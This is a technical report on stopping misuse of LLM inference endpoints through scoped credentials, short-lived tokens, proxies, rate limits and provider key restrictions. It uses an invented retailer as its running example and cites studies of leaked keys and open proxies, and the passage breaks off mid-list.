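# Preventing reuse of a model inference endpoint outside its intended application: short-lived tokens, rate limits and scoped credentials

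## What a model endpoint is and how it gets used outside its application

An inference endpoint is a network address that accepts a request, runs a machine-learning model on it and returns the output. A company that adds an AI feature to its product usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The provider bills by the model token, a piece of text a few characters long that the model reads or writes, so every request costs somebody money. The text of a request doesn't show where it came from, since a stranger's script can send exactly the same words as a shopper's chat window. To restrict an endpoint to one application, its owner has to add information about the source to each request and refuse requests that lack it.

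The example throughout this report is an invented retailer with a help assistant on its website and in its phone app, where shoppers ask about deliveries and returns. The assistant handles 60,000 requests a day at an average cost of half a cent, so the retailer pays $300 a day, or about $9,000 a month. Two other programs run on the same company network: a job that writes a nightly sales report and a tool that staff use to look up orders. Neither program needs to use the assistant's endpoint.

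### One request, from screen to model

A shopper opens the phone app, signs in and asks where a parcel is. The question takes a route close to the standard workflow for AI applications described in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

When the shopper signs in, the retailer's login service gives the app a credential, either a session cookie or an access token. The app attaches this credential to the question and sends both to the retailer's server. That server is a backend proxy, which forwards requests from the app to the model provider. It checks the credential, finds the shopper's account, and checks what the account may do and how much it has already used.

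If the request passes the proxy's checks, the proxy adds the retailer's standing instructions to the question and sends a second request to the provider. It authenticates this request with the provider key, a long-lived secret that the provider issued to the retailer, and does not forward the shopper's credential. Anyone who holds the provider key can run models on the retailer's bill. The provider checks the key, runs the model and charges the retailer's account. The proxy then passes the answer back to the phone, either whole or in pieces as the model writes it, and records the use against the shopper's account.

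So there are two inference endpoints to protect. Calling the provider's address requires the provider key. The retailer decides what credential, if any, is needed to call the proxy's address.

### Credentials and what they establish

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. NIST's *Glossary*, part of the American standards institute's digital identity guidelines, defines authentication as proof that a claimant controls something bound to an account, such as a password or a cryptographic key, and authorising as making "a decision to grant access". For the retailer, authentication ties a request to one shopper's account, and authorisation lets that account question the assistant but not, for instance, choose a more expensive model.

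Web servers report failed authentication and failed authorisation with different codes. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), which covers the use of tokens in OAuth 2.0, the internet's main authorisation framework, assigns code 401 to an expired or malformed token and code 403 to a valid token that does not cover the requested operation. The official name of code 401 is "Unauthorized", which is confusing because the code signals failed authentication. An endpoint that checks only authentication will carry out any operation for a caller with a valid account, and many people who reuse endpoints have one.

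Most of the credentials in this chain are bearer tokens. Like a cinema ticket, a bearer token works for anyone who presents it, without proof that it was issued to them. The app puts the token in a header of each request and sends it over an encrypted connection. Encryption prevents eavesdroppers on the network from reading the token, but the phone's owner can still inspect everything the app sends and copy the token into another program.

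The threats that Jones and Hardt list for such tokens include replay, where someone presents a token again after its first use, and redirect, where someone presents a token made for one server to a different server, which wrongly accepts it. They require a limited lifetime to counter replay and recommend one hour or less. They also recommend that the issuer write the intended recipient, called the audience, into the token to counter redirect.

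The usual container for such statements is the JSON Web Token, or JWT, which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015), in *RFC 7519*, define. In its common signed form a JWT is a string in three parts with full stops between them: a header that names the signing method, a set of statements called claims, and a signature. Decoded, the claims in a token for the retailer's assistant might look like this:

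```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "sub": "shopper-4711",
  "aud": "help-assistant",
  "scope": "assistant.ask",
  "exp": 1796472000
}
```

The first two lines name the issuer and the shopper. The other claims, together with the signature, do the work of restriction:

- The signature covers the header and the claims. The login service computes it with a key that shoppers do not have, and if anyone alters a single character of the claims, the proxy's check fails. The signature does not hide anything. A shopper can read the token but cannot extend it.
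- `exp` is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970; the value here is noon, Universal Time, on 5 December 2026. From that moment a server must refuse the token, give or take a few minutes for clocks that disagree.
- `aud` is the audience. A server that does not find its own name there must refuse the token.
- `scope` lists what the token permits, in this case asking the assistant a question and nothing else.

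These protections are weaker by default than they look. Jones and colleagues make all their standard claims optional, and their audience rule applies only when the `aud` claim is present, so a token without `aud` can be presented to any server without breaking their rules. *RFC 9068*, a later standard by Bertocci, closes this gap for access tokens by making `exp` and `aud` compulsory and requiring the receiving server to check both, along with the issuer and signature. It still lets the implementer choose how long a token lasts. Its sample token expires about 245 days after it is issued, so a developer who copies that lifetime will get a token that passes every check but is not short-lived.

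None of these fields ties a token to the genuine app either, so a token that a shopper copies from the phone works in any program until it expires.

### Five kinds of reuse

The best-documented kind begins with a stolen provider key. For example, a developer at the retailer might accidentally publish a code file containing the key, and a stranger could then use it to run a coding assistant on the retailer's account. Security writers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). The term mainly refers to theft using stolen keys or cloud accounts, though some writers, including Morin (2026) in *LLMjacking*, also apply it to open endpoints. Thieves get keys through phishing and from leaked source code, badly configured servers and apps that ship with the key inside. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that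 Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. These are the extremes among cases serious enough to investigate, so they don't indicate the average loss.

If a backend proxy asks for no credential, outsiders can use the model without stealing the provider key. Suppose the retailer's developers keep the key on the server but let the proxy answer every request. Anyone who notices the proxy's address in the browser's network log can send it requests, and the proxy will attach the key. Between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions against exposed AI systems, about 972 a day, as Techzine reported. Estimates of how much of such traffic is hostile vary. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study that also used decoys, notes that requests to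 an open server are not malicious by default, because legitimate research scanners constantly probe the whole internet. It still recorded explicit attempts at exploitation, including some to take over the machine and mine cryptocurrency.

Requiring a credential does not prevent someone from repackaging an app's endpoint as a general service. The caller uses a free account or an anonymous session, as any visitor can, and puts a small program called an adapter in front of the endpoint. The adapter translates between the app's message format and the format that common AI tools expect, so that those tools can use the app as if it were a model provider. The hosting company Vercel describes one such project, Chipotlai Max, which used the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-support chatbot to power a coding assistant. Hou and colleagues found 513 public projects that repackage free access to 64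 AI services in this way.

Reuse can also come from inside the company. Suppose the programmer who maintains the retailer's nightly report wants a summary paragraph at the top, finds that the assistant's endpoint is reachable from the same network, and has the report job call it. This improves the report, but the assistant's budget now pays for the summaries, the usage figures no longer describe only shoppers, and a fault in the job can use up capacity that customers need. If the job presents a token that another internal service issued to it, and the proxy accepts that token, this is a case of redirect without an attacker.

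Model extraction is a different sort of loss because the caller wants the answers themselves. A competitor uses a script to send the assistant several hundred thousand varied questions, stores the replies, and trains its own cheaper model to imitate them. Each request may look like an ordinary question from a valid account. The competitor might pay for the calls and still profit, so defences that work by making stolen computing expensive are less effective here.

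### Why reuse pays

Websites have always attracted bots, and most owners tolerate some of them because a web request costs almost nothing. In May 2026, Vercel put its own price at about $2 per million requests. A single prompt to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, can cost $2 on a leading model, which is a million times as much as a web request. Vercel's example is at the top of the range. The retailer's answers cost half a cent each, 1/400 of that, but this is still 2,500 times the price of a web request.

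Inference theft means running a model at someone else's expense without permission, for one's own use or for resale. A reseller pays nothing for the model, so it can undercut the provider by almost any margin. Vercel reckons that resale at 5 to 10% of the list price is still a good business. If a reseller took 60,000 half-cent calls a day from the retailer, the retailer would lose $300 a day and the reseller would take in $15 to $30 at those prices.

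Out of that $15 to $30, the reseller has to pay for network addresses, throwaway accounts and the upkeep of the adapter. This is at most a twentieth of a cent per call, so a check that costs the reseller more than that to get past makes resale unprofitable, even if it can be beaten. The argument is weaker against a person who wants the calls for private use, because they compare the effort with the full list price and will put up with ten or twenty times as much of it. It is also weaker when stolen calls are larger than a shopper's question. Coding tools send long prompts, and if the proxy forwards them, each call is worth far more than half a cent and the reseller can afford to spend more on getting it.

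Vercel has a commercial interest in this problem, since it sells a bot-detection service, BotID, as the remedy. It has also been a target. On 12 April 2026, traffic to the chat assistant in its documentation rose to about ten times the normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute, which Vercel equates to more than $10,000 a day. That is slightly over half a cent per request, very near the retailer's figure. The daily rate overstates the sum at risk, because Vercel counted hundreds of thousands of bot requests over two days, which at that price would have cost in the low thousands of dollars if all of them had gone through.

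People buy unofficial access to models for reasons besides saving money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) traces the market to two causes: providers do not sell in every country, and their prices suit companies better than students. It also notes that official terms forbid the resale of keys. Some customers will pay the official price or more to get access. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examined twenty services that relay requests to leading models and found that ten charged less than the official price and ten charged the same or more. The sample was not random, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole, but it does show that a high price does not prove honest supply and that relaying requests does not prove theft. According to David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, one low-priced reseller that Google believes runs on stolen keys offers unlimited use for about $60 a month.

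### Harm besides the bill

Besides forwarding text, the retailer's proxy adds the instructions that keep the assistant on the subject of parcels, filters inputs and outputs, keeps a log, and limits each shopper's use. A thief with the provider key can bypass these controls by calling the provider directly. The thief's requests don't appear in the retailer's log, but the provider records them under the retailer's account, so the retailer has to explain any that the provider forbids.

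Repackaging leaves the proxy in place but defeats it in another way. The proxy still logs requests, but under the wrong names. Hou and colleagues point out that many people behind one adapter can use a product under a single identity. Banning that identity stops the adapter's operator only until they register another account, and a per-shopper limit counts everyone behind the adapter as one person. Those people also take a risk, because the operator handles every prompt they send.

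Auth0, which sells login services, warns that someone who steals a key also gains access to any custom models, internal prompts or sensitive data it unlocks. A company that runs a model on its own machines may have no usage bill to alert it to reuse. *OllamaDrama* observes that the first sign can instead be the service slowing down or stopping for its intended users.

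## Keeping the provider's key out of the app

A company that builds its provider key into an app gives the key to everyone who installs it. OpenAI tells its customers never to put a key in a browser or mobile app, however well they think they can hide it. Even if the key is hidden, the app has to send the complete key to the provider to get an answer from the model, and it does this from a device that belongs to somebody else.

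In a browser the key is easy to find, because the browser downloads the site's code and its developer tools show every file and request. On a phone, the owner can get round the encryption on an app's traffic. The phone accepts a server whose certificate comes from an issuer it trusts, and the owner can add an issuer to the trusted list. A program on the owner's laptop, of the kind developers use to debug their own apps, can then relay messages between the phone and the server and display them as plain text.

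Disguising the key helps very little. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a third of the working credentials found in a search of the public web were encoded in ways that anyone can reverse without a password. On Android, *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that read keys from the outgoing requests of 13 apps in which a search of the code had found none. A developer can scramble the key in the code or have a server send it after launch, but the app still has to include it in those requests.

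### Three designs

Suppose the retailer's developers have not yet built their proxy and are choosing between three designs.

In the first design, the app holds the provider key. It combines the shopper's question with the retailer's standing instructions, attaches the key and sends the request straight to the provider. Anyone who captures one such request can use the key from another computer, with any model it permits and prompts of any length, until someone revokes it. They may also get the standing instructions. *Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the 54 iPhone apps caught sending a provider key sent their instructions in the same request. Because every copy of the app uses the same key, the retailer cannot block only the thief. Revoking the key stops the assistant for all shoppers until they install a new version.

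In the second design, a backend proxy holds the key and answers every request without requiring a login. An outsider who captures one request learns the proxy's address and the format it expects, and can get answers at the retailer's expense. How useful those answers are depends on what the proxy lets the caller set. In one chat app that Gao and colleagues examined, the caller's request named the model, supplied the standing instructions and set the maximum length of the answer, so the proxy was close to a free general-purpose model. The retailer has no credential to revoke and no account to suspend. It can block network addresses or move the proxy to a new address, but moving the proxy breaks the retailer's own app.

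In the third design, the shopper signs in first, and the proxy checks the app's token and the shopper's allowance before it attaches the key. A person who captures a request from their own phone gets a token for their own account, which they can use to run the assistant from a script until the token expires or the account reaches its limits. The retailer can see which account is responsible and suspend it.

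A login identifies each caller and limits their use, but it doesn't confine them to the app. Hou and colleagues traced 1,588 routes by which public projects reach free AI products, and in 83.2% of them the project's own code reproduces the product's requests, with no browser or official app running. Callers can also get around a login's limits if new identities are easy to obtain. Some of the Android apps that Ibrahim and colleagues tested issue tokens to guests automatically. One allowed five free questions per token, and the researchers' script requested a new token whenever the five ran out.

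### How often iPhone apps get this wrong

Gao and colleagues measured how common these designs are. In October 2025 they searched the American App Store for model names and phrases such as "AI writer" and found 5,619 distinct apps. They drew a stratified random sample of 1,092, and six students tried each app on real iPhones. The team dropped 648 apps, which left 444 to test. The dropped apps included 318 that put the AI feature behind a payment, a registration barrier or a demand for the user's own key, and 222 in which the students could find no AI feature.

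For each of these, a tester sent a preset question while a laptop recorded the phone's traffic. Software then searched the recording for credentials and for replies in the format models produce. To check whether a credential worked, the researchers either replayed the captured request once, with harmless text and a tight limit on answer length, or made a free request, such as listing the available models.

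The replay succeeded for 282 apps, which the paper reports as both 64% of the 444 tested and 26% of the 1,092 sampled. Of the 282, 54 sent a provider key in plain text, and 42 of those keys were OpenAI's. Another 92 used a proxy that answered without any credential, and the other 136 sent a bearer token that worked again when replayed. The paper also counts 60 apps that called a provider directly, which are the 54 with plaintext keys and six more that sent bearer tokens.

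The 136 apps are weaker evidence of bad design than the rest. The researchers took these tokens from their own phones, and a bearer token should work for its holder until it expires. An app built exactly to the third design would land in this group if the researchers replayed its token in time. Some of the 136 had real faults, such as tokens that never expire, but the count doesn't separate them from sound apps. The 146 apps in the other two groups, a third of those tested, had either exposed the key or left the proxy open to anyone.

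A smaller pilot had similar results. In *Your Key is Mine*, Gao, Wang and Zhang counted only embedded keys and open proxies, and found them in 52 of 203 iPhone apps that called a model (26%). Open proxies were more common than embedded keys in both studies, by 34 to 18 in the pilot and 92 to 54 in the larger one. The two studies share a team and a method, so any systematic error would affect both.

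Most of the affected apps in the larger study are obscure. Half have 16 or fewer user ratings, and only 15% have more than 1,000, although one has over 2.3 million. The one-third figure therefore mainly describes free apps from small developers and may overstate the risk at a retailer with its own security staff.

### Why a server did not help the 92

Of the 282 apps, 222 sent their requests to a backend, 67 of them on a cloud platform such as Firebase and 155 on the developer's own domain. The 92 apps with open proxies kept the key secret, but outsiders could still use the proxy to get the model's answers.

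The move to a server even removed one check. With the key in the app, the provider at least refuses callers who don't have it. An open proxy adds a valid key to every caller's request, so the provider sees only authenticated requests from the developer's server and has no reason to refuse them.

Moving the key out of the app still has some value. An attacker can't use the key on the provider's other services, and the developer can add a login, a rate limit and logging at the proxy. But these controls aren't automatic, and when Gao and colleagues retested the apps 90 days after warning the developers, 31 of the open proxies still accepted requests from anyone.

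### Hiding the traffic

Some developers try to stop outsiders from reading the app's requests. Among the 444 apps, Gao and colleagues identified 143 that resisted interception in some way, but they still read the traffic of 58 of them.

| Technique | Apps using it | Apps still read |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the phone's setting that routes traffic through another computer | 59 | 48 |
| Extra encryption inside the encrypted connection | 13 | 2 |
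| Going silent under interception | 11 | 5 |
| Producing no traffic that either capture method could see | 8 | 0 |
| Refusing to run in a test environment | 5 | 0 |
| Using WebSocket, a continuous two-way channel, in place of ordinary web requests | 4 | 0 |
| Two or more techniques together | 43 | 3 |
| All | 143 | 58 |

Ignoring the phone's proxy setting was the most popular technique and the weakest. The researchers got around it by sending all of the phone's traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) that they controlled. Combining techniques worked much better. The researchers could read the traffic of 3 of the 43 apps that did this, compared with 55 of the 100 that used a single technique.

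These figures are rough. According to the paper's text, nobody got past extra encryption used alone, but its table counts 2 successes out of 13. The text also gives 85 as the number of apps that resisted every attempt, but 421 of the 444 went forward as candidates for leakage, which leaves only 23. The researchers also inferred each technique from its symptoms. Some apps that used WebSocket may have defeated the recording tool by accident, because WebSocket is a common way to stream a chat reply as the model writes it.

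More importantly, the tool examined only network traffic, not the apps themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues looked inside Android apps and found 25 that ran their own cryptography on each request before sending it. They made the running apps do the cryptography for them, without working out each scheme, and got unrestricted access to the model in 11 cases. An app must contain whatever it needs to produce a valid request, and the phone's owner can use that to send a different question. An outsider may not need to read the traffic at all. Hou and colleagues grouped their routes into 682 combinations of project, product and method, and 113 of these passed the outsider's prompt through the product's real web page or official client.

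Hiding traffic is still useful because it delays attackers. Ibrahim and colleagues skipped 11 apps that checked for tampering and 4 with heavy obfuscation, because getting past these defences was not trivial. A reseller with one target can spend longer on it than researchers with 181 apps to study, and only has to do the work once, however many calls follow. If someone then publishes the method, as the maintainers of Hou's 513 projects do, the next person has almost no work to do.

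Hiding the app's traffic doesn't help the retailer decide whom the proxy should serve. A correctly encrypted request shows that the sender has a copy of the app or has learned its format. Every shopper's copy works the same way, so the retailer can't use the encryption to identify an account, set an allowance or revoke access, but can do all three with a login. Attestation serves a separate purpose, which is to provide signed evidence from the phone that the app is genuine, and it also depends on a check at the server.

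### The same mistake elsewhere

Demir and colleagues examined the landing pages of about 10 million sites as a browser would load them. They tested credentials for 14 services and found 1,748 that worked, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 sites. They didn't count how many sites use a model, so their results don't give a rate to compare with the iPhone figures. JavaScript files held 84% of the exposures, and 62% of those were in bundles, the combined files that a build tool produces before a site goes live. A key can enter a bundle during the build without appearing in the source code, so a scan of the code repository would miss it.

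Ibrahim and colleagues got past at least one restriction in 127 of 181 Android apps. That total includes getting a model to leave its permitted topic, which is a different problem from inference theft. More relevant to inference theft, 11 apps exposed a provider's credential, and in 95 of the 115 apps with a payment limit, the researchers could keep querying the model for free. Their automated tool produced working scripts for 120 of 2,950 apps, or 4%. This low rate reflects the tool's limits more than the apps' security, because the tool often failed to reach the chat screen. When people did that step by hand for 40 of the failures, the tool succeeded with 18.

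Some of these leaks came from sample code. All 22 keyboard apps that used a toolkit called Tappa contained the key, and many of their developers had copied Tappa's example without realising that the key gave access to a language model.

A key can also become dangerous after the app has shipped. For years developers treated Google keys in apps as low-risk identifiers for services such as maps. If someone later enables Gemini, Google's model, on the same project, the old key may be able to run it. Quokka's *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access* reports hard-coded Google keys in 39.5% of 250,000 Android apps. These keys might be affected, but nobody has shown that most of them can access Gemini. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) describes 32 keys in 22 popular apps that the security firm CloudSEK identified as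 open to this abuse.

Broader scans give large percentages because they count more kinds of secret. *Evaluating Large Language Models in detecting Secrets in Android Apps* (2025) found secrets in 2,124 of 5,000 apps. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* gives a figure of 72% for Android AI apps, but this includes project identifiers, which don't by themselves let anyone run a model.

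Agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that an AI agent loads to do a particular job, can also expose credentials. People share these skills publicly. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sampled 17,022 skills from one marketplace and found 520 that leaked credentials, including 83 designed to do so. In 107 skills, the publisher had written a credential into the files, so everyone who installed the skill received it, much as with a key in an app.

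The more common fault, found in 352 skills, was code that exposed credentials in its output, usually through a leftover debugging line. The agent software captures this output and adds it to the text the model reads, so someone who can steer the conversation can ask for the credential. The exposed credential usually belongs to the person running the skill. The retailer can make the same mistake on its own server if the proxy logs the key or a developer pastes it into the assistant's instructions.

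Deleting an exposed key from the files doesn't disable it. Chen and colleagues found that credentials publishers had removed from their skills remained in more than 50 independent copies. Two weeks after Demir and colleagues began warning site owners, the number of exposed credentials had halved, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. An analysis of 10,331 phone apps, summarised in the University of Vienna's *Distinguished Paper Award ACM CCS 2025*, also found developers removing secrets from new versions and forgetting to revoke them.

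### Where the retailer's key goes

The retailer should keep the provider key only on the proxy. OpenAI's *Production best practices* recommends creating the key under a service account, an identity that belongs to the application, so that the assistant doesn't depend on one developer's personal key. The retailer should store the key in the cloud platform's secret store, which passes it to the proxy as an environment variable, a setting that a program reads when it starts. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* also recommends encrypted secret storage over a settings file on a cloud server. This advice applies only to the server, because a website's build tool can copy environment variables into the public bundle. Demir and colleagues name such misconfigurations among the causes of the leaks they found. The website build should therefore have no access to the key, and the team should scan the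 source code, the finished bundle and the finished phone app before each release.

OpenAI also advises setting an expiry date on the key and replacing it on a schedule. On supported platforms, the retailer can avoid storing a key. The proxy proves its identity to OpenAI through the cloud platform and receives a short-lived access token, so a thief who copies the server's settings finds no long-lived secret.

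The proxy should check the shopper's login before it attaches the key, and it should build its reply from the answer text alone. Gao and colleagues found a proxy that passed on the provider's response headers, which disclosed the developer's OpenAI organisation and project. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that some servers return the model's full input, which sometimes contains a key.

If an earlier version of the retailer's app contained the key, the team should release a version that uses the proxy, give shoppers a short period to update, and then revoke the old key. Shoppers who haven't updated by then will lose the assistant, but waiting for everyone to update would leave a working key in every old copy of the app.

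## Limiting what each credential can do

A provider key stored on the proxy is out of shoppers' reach, but it can still leak through a log, a backup or a developer's laptop. The harm then depends on what the key permits. The principle of least privilege is to give each credential only the permissions its job requires. The retailer's assistant only needs to send text to one model and read the reply, but OpenAI's default key permits far more.

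Providers can restrict a key to particular applications, projects, models, operations and source networks, cap its spending, and set an expiry date. Each limit stops some kinds of reuse, but none lets the provider distinguish a shopper's question from anyone else's.

### Applications and projects

An OpenAI project holds keys, files and settings. According to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*, a customer can create up to 2,000 projects, and each key works only with its own project's resources. Anthropic's equivalent is a workspace. Customers can have up to 100, and each key belongs to one workspace, according to Anthropic's *Workspaces*. Customers can't move a key to another workspace, so a team that began with one shared key has to issue new ones to separate its programs.

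The retailer should create one project for the assistant, another for the nightly report and a third for testing. If the assistant's key leaks, the thief can't use it to read the report job's files, and the retailer can revoke it without stopping the other programs. Giving the report job its own key also removes the main reason the job's programmer would have to borrow the assistant's endpoint. But the thief can still use the assistant's key to run models at the retailer's expense.

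OpenAI makes one exception to the separation between projects. Other projects can access fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own data, if those models are in the organisation's Default project. A retailer that trains a model on customer emails should therefore do so in a different project.

Two applications in the same project also need separate credentials, because the provider can't tell them apart if they use the same key. Giving each application its own service account solves this. OpenAI limits each service account to one project.

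### Models and operations

Limiting a key to a list of permitted models makes it less useful to a thief. Someone who steals a key to run a coding assistant usually wants a leading model, while a help assistant may need only a small, cheap one. OpenAI sets this list for each project. Groq, which hosts models, likewise applies its restrictions to the organisation and project rather than to individual keys, according to its *Model permissions* page. Two programs that need different models therefore need separate projects. The list doesn't stop a thief from using the small model in large volumes.

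Groq lets customers list either the models they allow or the models they block. An allowlist is safer because a blocklist permits any model not on it, including expensive models released after the list was written.

A key may permit operations besides running a model. OpenAI has separate permissions for listing models, running them, fine-tuning them and handling files. The assistant only needs to run a model, so the retailer can remove the other permissions. A thief then can't download the retailer's uploaded documents or start training jobs at the retailer's expense. The "Read Only" setting is not a safe substitute, because it still lets the thief read files.

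Two of OpenAI's defaults need attention:

- The key that comes with a new service account can read and write everything in its project. The dialog for creating such keys has no permission settings, so the retailer has to narrow the key afterwards.
- In OpenAI's table of roles, a single permission covers chat, audio, embeddings and images. A thief with that permission could generate pictures unless the project's model list excludes image models.

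If a person has several roles, OpenAI adds their permissions together, so giving a narrow role to someone who already has a broad one does not restrict them. But a request made with a user's key must be allowed by both the key's permissions and the user's role in the project, so narrowing the key's permissions does reduce access.

Even the narrowest of these permissions, "run a model", does not limit what the model is asked to do. It allows a request to write a computer program as well as a question about a parcel.

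### Network, spending and expiry

An IP allowlist is a list of network addresses from which a provider will accept requests. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that, once a list is in place, OpenAI rejects requests from any other address, even if they carry a valid key. This is the most useful limit against a stolen key, because the key won't work from the thief's own computer. Customers can apply the list to the whole organisation or to one project.

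The allowlist requires the proxy to have a fixed outgoing address. OpenAI checks the address after the retailer's network equipment has changed it, so if all the retailer's programs reach the internet through one shared address, OpenAI can't distinguish the report job from the proxy. The list also doesn't stop an intruder on the proxy, or an outsider who sends requests through a proxy that requires no login. It covers only API requests, so someone with a stolen password can still sign in to OpenAI's website.

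Google lets developers restrict an API key by IP address, website or app. The website restriction relies on a header in which the browser identifies the page that made the request, but a script can fake this header, as Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026) points out.

A spending limit reduces the possible loss, but a thief can use up the allowance and leave none for shoppers. OpenAI only monitors spending against the limit until the customer turns on hard enforcement. An expiry date disables forgotten copies of a key, but doesn't help against a thief who uses the key the day it is stolen. OpenAI lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for new keys, which prevents developers from creating permanent ones.

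### Replacing the key with an identity

All of these limits apply to a key that anyone holding it can use. OpenAI recommends workload identity federation, which needs no key and ties access to the program's identity instead. The retailer's cloud platform issues the proxy a signed JWT, which the proxy exchanges for a short-lived access token from the provider.

In OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*, an administrator writes a mapping, which lists the claims the JWT must contain and the service account it may use. OpenAI checks the JWT's signature and issues a token only if the claims fully match exactly one active mapping for that service account. The mapping can remove permissions from the service account but can't add any. If the report job has its own identity on the cloud platform, OpenAI will refuse it the assistant's token, even if the two programs share a network address.

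An overly broad mapping can undo this. OpenAI accepts a wildcard at the end of a claim's value, so a mapping that admits every identity beginning with the retailer's name would also admit the report job. The retailer should specify the proxy's exact identity in the mapping.

Anthropic's system works similarly. Its tokens expire in minutes and are "bounded by the service account's roles", according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. Each token covers one workspace, but an administrator can enable a rule for several workspaces or all of them, and the program then selects one. The retailer should enable the rule only for the assistant's workspace.

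Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the JWT. An intruder who can run code on the proxy can also use the proxy's identity.

Amazon and Microsoft control access to models with the same permission systems they use for the rest of their clouds. On Amazon Bedrock, which runs models from several developers, an identity policy lists the permitted actions and the models they apply to. The retailer can allow the proxy's identity to run one model and nothing else. Bedrock also offers API keys, but each key has the permissions of the identity behind it, so it is limited only if that identity's policy is. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the retailer can assign the proxy a role that permits running models but not deploying them, then disable key login for that resource so that a copied key won't work there.

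### One policy and four requests

Suppose the retailer keeps using a key because its hosting platform doesn't support federation. A policy for that key might look like this, with an invented model name and a network address reserved for examples:

```
POLICY for the key "assistant-production"

ALLOW a request only if
    project              = help-assistant
    operation            = run a model
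    model                = small-chat-model
    source address       = 203.0.113.10   (used only by the proxy)
    date                 is before 5 March 2027
    spending this month  is below $12,000

OTHERWISE refuse
```

The spending limit leaves $3,000 above the assistant's usual $9,000 a month. The policy gives these results for four requests made in December 2026, with spending below the limit:

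| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy forwards a shopper's question about a late parcel to the small model. | Allowed | Every condition holds. |
| A thief sends the same question with a copied key from a rented server. | Refused | The source address is wrong. |
| A developer's script on the proxy uses the key to download stored files. | Refused | The operation is wrong. |
| A person signed in as a shopper asks for a computer program, and the proxy forwards the request to the small model. | Allowed | Every condition holds. |

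Provider permissions can't block the fourth request, because it comes with the right key, from the right address, for the right model. Only the retailer's proxy can check who sent the request and whether it fits the assistant's purpose, so the proxy has to apply those restrictions.

On OpenAI's platform, the retailer would set the operation and expiry date on the key, and the model, address and spending limit on the project. The retailer should then send test requests like these four, because one missing setting can allow much more than the written policy does.

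### How Google's map keys came to open Gemini

A credential can gain permissions without anyone editing it. This happened to Google API keys, which all begin with "AIza" and which app developers treated as harmless identifiers. Google had encouraged this for more than a decade by telling developers that the keys were not secrets. In its Maps instructions, it told them to paste the key into the page's HTML, where any visitor could read it.

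*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) reported that Google later accepted the same keys for Gemini without warning project owners. Suppose the retailer had put a Maps key on its store-finder page, and three years later a developer enabled the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project. Anyone who copied the key from the page could then run Gemini at the retailer's expense, exhaust its quota and read files it had uploaded to Gemini.

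The cause was how Google calculated a key's permissions. New keys were unrestricted by default, and unless a key was restricted to a list of services, it worked with every service enabled in the project, including those enabled years later. The developer who enabled Gemini for one program therefore also enabled it for every unrestricted key in the project.

Leon's team at Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Their owners included major financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The researchers successfully used it to request a list of Gemini models.

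The count covers only pages in that archive, so the whole web probably had more affected keys. It is stronger evidence than Quokka's figure for Android apps because every key counted could access Gemini.

Truffle Security reported the problem to Google on 21 November 2025. Four days later, Google replied that the behaviour was intended. The researchers sent examples from Google's own sites on 1 December, and the next day Google reclassified the report as a bug and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had begun blocking the exposed keys from accessing Gemini. In January it classified the flaw as a privilege escalation, meaning that a credential gains permissions it should not have. Google was still working on the underlying cause when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 19 February 2026.

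Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) includes developers' reports of large bills: $1 million for one developer, $10,000 for a small business in Canada, and $82,000 within 48 hours for a developer on Reddit. These reports come from the victims themselves, and Truffle Security makes a tool for finding leaked keys. The Reddit post describes a stolen Gemini key that may never have been a public map key, so it is weak evidence of harm from this flaw.

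On 7 May 2026, Google began blocking unrestricted keys that had been unused for a long time, and on 19 June the Gemini API stopped accepting any unrestricted keys, as Google announced. New keys from Google AI Studio, its website for Gemini developers, are now "authorization keys". Each is bound to a service account and works only with Gemini by default.

Google also planned to refuse all older-style keys, including restricted ones, in September 2026. Abbi Labs' guide, updated on 29 November, still lists only unrestricted keys as refused, so it is unclear whether Google kept to that date. A team that still uses an older key should replace it either way. It should not then rely on Google Cloud's usage metrics for service accounts to spot misuse, because Google says those metrics leave out requests made with authorization keys.

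The retailer can protect itself from similar changes at any provider by keeping public keys and AI services in separate projects and explicitly listing the services each key can use. It should check those lists whenever someone creates a key or enables a new service.

### A gateway for many applications

A large company may have hundreds of programs that use models. If each program holds its own provider key, the security team has to find, restrict and replace hundreds of keys across several providers. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal avoids this with a gateway, a backend proxy shared by the whole company. The gateway is built on Envoy, an open-source program for routing network traffic. The gateway serves more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business uses, and handles about 200 billion model tokens a day.

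Programs that use the gateway's main interface never hold a provider key. A business application presents an internal credential bound to its entry in a register of applications. Developers use personal tokens tied to their company identity. The gateway then handles each request in this order:

1. It authenticates the caller and finds the requested model in its catalogue.
2. It checks whether the caller may use that model.
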